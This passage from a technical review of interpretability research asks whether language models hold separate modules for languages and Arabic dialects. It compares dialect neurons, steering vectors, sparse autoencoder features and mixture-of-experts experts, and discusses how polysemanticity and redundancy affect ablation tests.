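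Naming the dialect in an instruction usually worked as well as either intervention. An automatic score multiplies the probability that a text is in some dialect by the probability that it is in the right one. For Egyptian in ALLaM, this score was 0.31 without steering, 0.47 with the neurons, 0.51 with the vector and 0.63 with the instruction, so ALLaM can write much better Egyptian than it does by default. The instruction scored highest in six of the eight combinations of model and dialect.

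### How much of a dialect do the neurons cover?

To explain why the vector worked better, the researchers calculated how much of it the dialect neurons could produce. Together, a layer's dialect neurons can produce any combination of their output vectors, and coverage is the share of v that lies within those combinations:

coverage = ‖ the part of v the neurons can produce ‖² ÷ ‖ v ‖²

For example, suppose v is (3, 4) and the neurons can write only in the first direction. They can produce (3, 0), so coverage is 9 ÷ 25, or 36%.

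The dialect neurons covered between 5% and 21% of the vector, summed over layers. This sounds like a lot for less than 1% of the neurons, but random neurons cover a good deal too. In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, 400 output vectors can span a tenth of the space, so they would cover about a tenth of a vector pointing in a random direction. The researchers therefore drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer:

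| Dialect | ALLaM, selected | ALLaM, random | Fanar, selected | Fanar, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 20.6% | 11.5% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Beirut | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Rabat | 19.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| Aleppo | 12.1% | 9.2% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Doha | 11.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Riyadh | 9.2% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

On average, the selected neurons covered only three to four percentage points more than random ones. The difference was statistically significant for every dialect in Fanar, but only for Cairo and Beirut in ALLaM. Almost all of the 19.3% for Rabat in ALLaM would be expected by chance, although turning up those neurons made the Moroccan answers more authentic.

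Coverage also overstates what this kind of steering can do, because multiplying all the activations by the same number produces only one of many possible combinations.

The depth at which the vector worked suggests another reason for low coverage. The researchers mostly added it at about layer 20, long before the final layers where the dialect neurons cluster. The stream at layer 20 already differs between dialect and standard Arabic, and later layers can use that difference. Many of the late neurons may only respond to a dialect already determined in earlier layers and help produce words in it.

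### One language, many varieties

The Command A+ result and the dialect study can both be right, because a set of units can be necessary for what all varieties of Arabic share without distinguishing one variety from another. Suppose masking some experts raises the loss by 1.8 nats on each of standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and by 0.4 on English. Those experts would look like an Arabic module even if they did nothing to make a sentence Egyptian. The features that make it Egyptian could lie in many small changes to units that all the varieties use.

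That account fits the evidence, but it combines two very different experiments. Salomone and colleagues switched off experts in a multilingual model and measured how well it predicted text. Elozeiri and colleagues amplified neurons in two much smaller Arabic-centred models and measured what the models wrote. They didn't switch off each dialect's neurons and measure the loss on every variety, so a dialect could still depend on a small set of neurons even if amplifying them doesn't make the model write in that dialect.

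The Arabic experts of Command A+ may also serve mainly standard Arabic. The main test used Wikipedia, whose Arabic edition is in standard Arabic, and standard and dialect neurons overlap little in ALLaM and Fanar, so the result may not extend to speech-like text. FLORES-200 includes several Arabic dialects, so researchers could mask the same 16 experts and measure the loss on Egyptian and Moroccan versions of the passages they have already used.

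## Are neurons and experts the right units to test?

If researchers switch off the wrong units, a language can appear to be spread throughout a model even when the language has its own module. Removing a neuron that the model also uses for mathematics will hurt mathematics too, and removing an expert that has good substitutes will hurt almost nothing. Both results look like evidence against a language module.

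### When one neuron carries several features

Suppose two neurons carry two pieces of information between them: how Arabic the text is (a) and how mathematical it is (m).

neuron 1 = a + m

neuron 2 = a − m

Later layers can recover both exactly, because half the sum of the two neurons is a and half their difference is m. If neuron 1 is set to zero, the recovered value of a falls to 0.5 on Arabic text without mathematics (a = 1, m = 0), and the recovered value of m falls to 0.5 on English mathematics (a = 0, m = 1). Setting neuron 2 to zero has the same effect. A researcher relying on these ablations would conclude that the function is distributed, although the model keeps the two features perfectly separate. Subtracting a from both neurons would erase the Arabic feature and leave mathematics untouched.

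Both neurons are polysemantic, since each responds to two unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The example above involves no superposition, since it has as many neurons as features. Its neurons are polysemantic because the features don't line up with them.

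Superposition also makes it harder to remove one feature without damaging others. If three features share two neurons, in directions 120 degrees apart, erasing one direction removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two. With thousands of neurons, the angles can be much closer to 90 degrees, so erasing one feature removes much less of any other.

### Ablating learned features

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", as Anthropic (2023) put it. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units from a model's activations:

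features = ReLU(E × x + b)

reconstruction of x = D × features + c

Here x is a vector from the model, E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately with only a few features active at once. One autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B represents vectors of 2,048 numbers using 131,072 features, of which at most 32 are active on any token.

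Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They used translations of the same sentences in ten languages, including Arabic. For each language and layer, they ranked features by their average activation in that language minus their average in the other nine. In most languages, one feature stood far above the rest. They then erased the directions of the top two features from the stream:

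x ← x − (d · x) d

where d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The loss rose much more on the target language than on the others, by an amount that varied widely from layer to layer.

The low damage to other languages is partly a result of how this test works. If a Korean feature is close to zero on French text, removing it usually changes little there. The damage to the target language is more informative because it shows that the model uses these directions.

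French and Spanish overlapped here too. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, and erasing it hurt Spanish. In some layers, erasing both French features together hurt French more than the sum of the effects of erasing each alone, while the effects on Spanish and Japanese were roughly additive. In French, each feature may partly compensate for the loss of the other.

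The features respond to more than script and vocabulary. Deng and colleagues wrote sentences that ended in a noun from another language. French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish opening than they did alone, and activated their own language's feature less.

### A comparison with neurons

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* compares features and neurons directly, in 15 languages that don't include Arabic. Its method, SAE-LAPE, adapts LAPE to autoencoder features. To count as specific to a language, a feature has to be active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and it has to fire less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers.

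To suppress a feature, the researchers subtracted a fifth of its maximum activation at every token, whether or not the feature was active there. This shifts the vectors of every language by the same amount, so low damage to other languages is more meaningful here than in the previous study. Perplexity rose mainly in the target language. Suppressing LAPE's neurons in the same way had a weaker effect that spread more to other languages. Adding the features instead had little effect on the target language but sometimes severely disrupted others.

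As a check, the researchers suppressed features that all 15 languages share, at twice the strength. Perplexity rose in every language, with increases ranging from 10% in English and French to 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish. The method can therefore distinguish shared units from language-specific ones.

English was again an exception, as suppressing its features had a different effect from suppressing those of other languages. The researchers suggest that English dominates the training data of both the model and the autoencoders, and that the autoencoders may therefore split English into finer features that are active too rarely to qualify.

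This comparison doesn't establish that features are better units than neurons, because SAE-LAPE also uses a stricter rule than LAPE, accepting only features specific to a single language. A stricter rule can make neurons look much more selective too, as the distribution-aware method did in Llama-3.1-8B.

Learned features can also mix unrelated things. One "Turkish" feature responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and one "Japanese" feature was strongly active on Bulgarian word fragments. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

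### When other experts take over

Redundancy hides a module in a different way. If two experts both supply Arabic word endings and the model needs only one of them, researchers who remove experts one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Engmann and colleagues measured how much redundancy there is in OLMoE, which runs eight of its 64 experts per token in each of 16 layers. At 500 token positions in English text, they removed the active experts in one layer, starting with those the router had weighted most heavily:

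| Layer | Experts removed | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| First ten layers (those tested) | 7 of 8 | Under 0.083 nats |
| Last layer | 2 of 8 | 0.155 nats |
| Last layer | 7 of 8 | 0.431 nats |

Removing most of the active experts from an early or middle layer does little damage while every other layer is intact. Removing two from the last layer does more damage than removing seven from an earlier one. One reason may be that no later layers remain to make up for the loss. The experts in the last layer also contribute more. Removing one moved the residual stream about 41 times as far as removing one from the first layer.

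Overall usage statistics didn't predict which experts mattered, so the researchers tested whether the router's weight for an expert on a specific token was a better predictor. At each position, they compared the damage from removing the expert with the highest weight and the one with the lowest. The weight reliably predicted the damage in only one of 15 combinations of model and layer, OLMoE's last layer, where the average difference was only 0.23 standard deviations.

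Because of this redundancy, a null result means different things at different depths. If removing a few "Spanish" experts from a middle layer does no harm, that is little evidence about how the model handles Spanish, because removing almost any experts there does little harm. The last layers are a fairer place to test, at least in OLMoE. Routing also differs most between languages in the last layers of several models, and masking experts there changed the language of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers.

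### What is inside an expert?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts are good units to study, even though an expert is large and its neurons may do different jobs. They compared the neurons of experts with those of ordinary feed-forward blocks across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX or code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a classifier on only those neurons. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

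In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough for the classifier, while in ordinary models one neuron did much worse and the classifier needed more. The gap was widest for models that use a small share of their experts per token. OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion.

Some of this advantage comes from the setup. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also took the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE's 1,024 experts give many more chances of a good result than one block per layer. Evidence from classifiers also doesn't show that a neuron is necessary for the concept it tracks.

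Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each contributed most. Most descriptions were good enough to predict which new texts would strongly involve the expert. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in small tasks rather than broad domains. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

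The evidence for the descriptions comes from new test sentences. A calculation for 30 experts in OLMoE measured how much each one raised the score of a word it was supposed to promote, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was usually the top contributor or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any active expert that promotes the word at all will rank in the top eight. The calculation also doesn't remove the expert, so it can't show whether other experts would have promoted the word instead.

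If experts are this narrow, any one of them is a poor match for a whole language. Covering Arabic would take many experts, each for some part of its spelling, grammar or subject matter, and some of those parts would also occur in other languages.

### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation below the level of the expert. They scored every neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

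importance = √(sum over tokens of (g × a)²) × ‖w‖

Here g is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), a is the neuron's activation and ‖w‖ is the length of its output vector. They did this for chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text, and kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance. The neurons were concentrated in certain experts. On average, 13–23% of experts, depending on the model, held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for only one domain. Together, these experts contained 66–83% of those neurons. The rest were spread across the other experts, and the same expert could hold neurons for several domains.

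Experts with many neurons for a domain also tended to receive more tokens from that domain. This helps explain how a router can favour certain experts for Chinese text even though none of them is specific to Chinese.

The neurons identified depended on the text's format as well as its subject. Neuron lists for multiple-choice questions and for free writing in the same domain shared about 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for lists from two samples in the same format. A list of "Chinese neurons" based on exam questions may therefore differ substantially from one based on articles.

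Zhou and colleagues report that ablating a domain's top neurons shows that the models rely on them. This establishes that the neurons are necessary for the domain, but they may not be selective for it, since on average only 28–40% of a domain's top neurons were on no other list. Some of this overlap is between two formats of the same domain, but removing a full list would probably also affect other domains.

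Their pruning results offer more practical evidence that expert boundaries are a poor guide to what to prune. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the neurons, chosen across all experts, the six models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. Pruned this way, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 2.9 points higher over eleven tasks than it did with a method that deletes whole experts.

### Are neurons clean after all?

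If most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, any ablation of neurons would be hard to interpret. *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats it as established that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition.

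Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a pole. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Seemingly arbitrary mixtures often result from gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

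The percentages depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata's example is whether to group related idioms from two languages together. A neuron that responds to the same idea in French and Spanish may have a single meaning and still be useless as a French neuron. Neurons with single meanings make it easier to find out whether languages are separate, without making that separation more likely.

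The sign of a neuron's value also matters for ablation. Suppose a neuron's positive values help with Vietnamese and its negative values help with code. Setting the neuron to zero damages both, even though it never serves both on the same token. Researchers could avoid damaging code by zeroing only the positive values.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for the Gospel writer, although those two inputs look like a random mixture.

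They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. A function can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. If the same is true of languages, every neuron that helps with Arabic could have an understandable role in Arabic, and switching off a small set of them could still have little effect.

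Researchers also disagree about how many neurons a model needs at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92% of expert activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

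inneratom-ai also tested where the apparent cleanness of expert neurons comes from. In two mixture-of-experts models, a simple clustering program sorted the tokens into groups in place of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. The same may be true of the advantage that Herbst and colleagues report for experts.

These findings weaken the argument that neurons are too tangled to test. They don't settle how many neurons a language needs, which varies widely in the ablation studies.

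### Modules that training builds in

Studies of language neurons and experts mostly look for modules that emerged unplanned. Developers can also build modules in, in which case they know the modules' boundaries in advance. For example, the Egyptian Arabic model combines one expert trained on each script, and in *Beyond Data Filtering*, chosen texts can update only a reserved set of weights.

A model built with weights reserved for Arabic would be a better positive control than the one in the Command A+ study, although it couldn't establish that ordinary models separate their languages. Researchers would first confirm that removing all the reserved weights damages only the model's Arabic. They could then apply the usual selection method without giving it the locations of those weights. If the method failed to find them, its failure to find language-specific weights in other models would be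 weak evidence that those models have none.

### Reading a failed test

A set of units can fail a selectivity test because removing it does too little damage to its own language, or because it does too much to others. Either result may mean that the languages share their machinery. But each also has explanations that depend on the unit:

| Units switched off | Little damage to the target language | Much damage to other languages |
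|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Other neurons take over, or the list is incomplete | The neurons carry several features, or their two signs have different uses |
| Experts | The router's next choices work nearly as well | The experts contain neurons with other uses |
| Learned features | The autoencoder divided the language among many features | Related languages share the feature |

Removing more and more units would test the explanations in the middle column. If other neurons or experts have been compensating for the removed ones, damage to the target language should rise sharply once enough are removed, while damage to other languages should stay small.

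For the last column, researchers would need to test a smaller unit. The Chinese experts in Command A+ failed the test because masking them also hurt English. Researchers could keep those experts running and remove only the neurons inside them that contribute most on Chinese text and little on English. If performance in Chinese still dropped but English recovered, Chinese would have a module smaller than an expert. If performance still dropped in both, the better explanation would be that the two languages share computation.

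Smaller units raise the risk of false positives. Among two million features, some will look selective for a language by chance in any one corpus, so researchers would have to choose the features on one corpus and test them on another.
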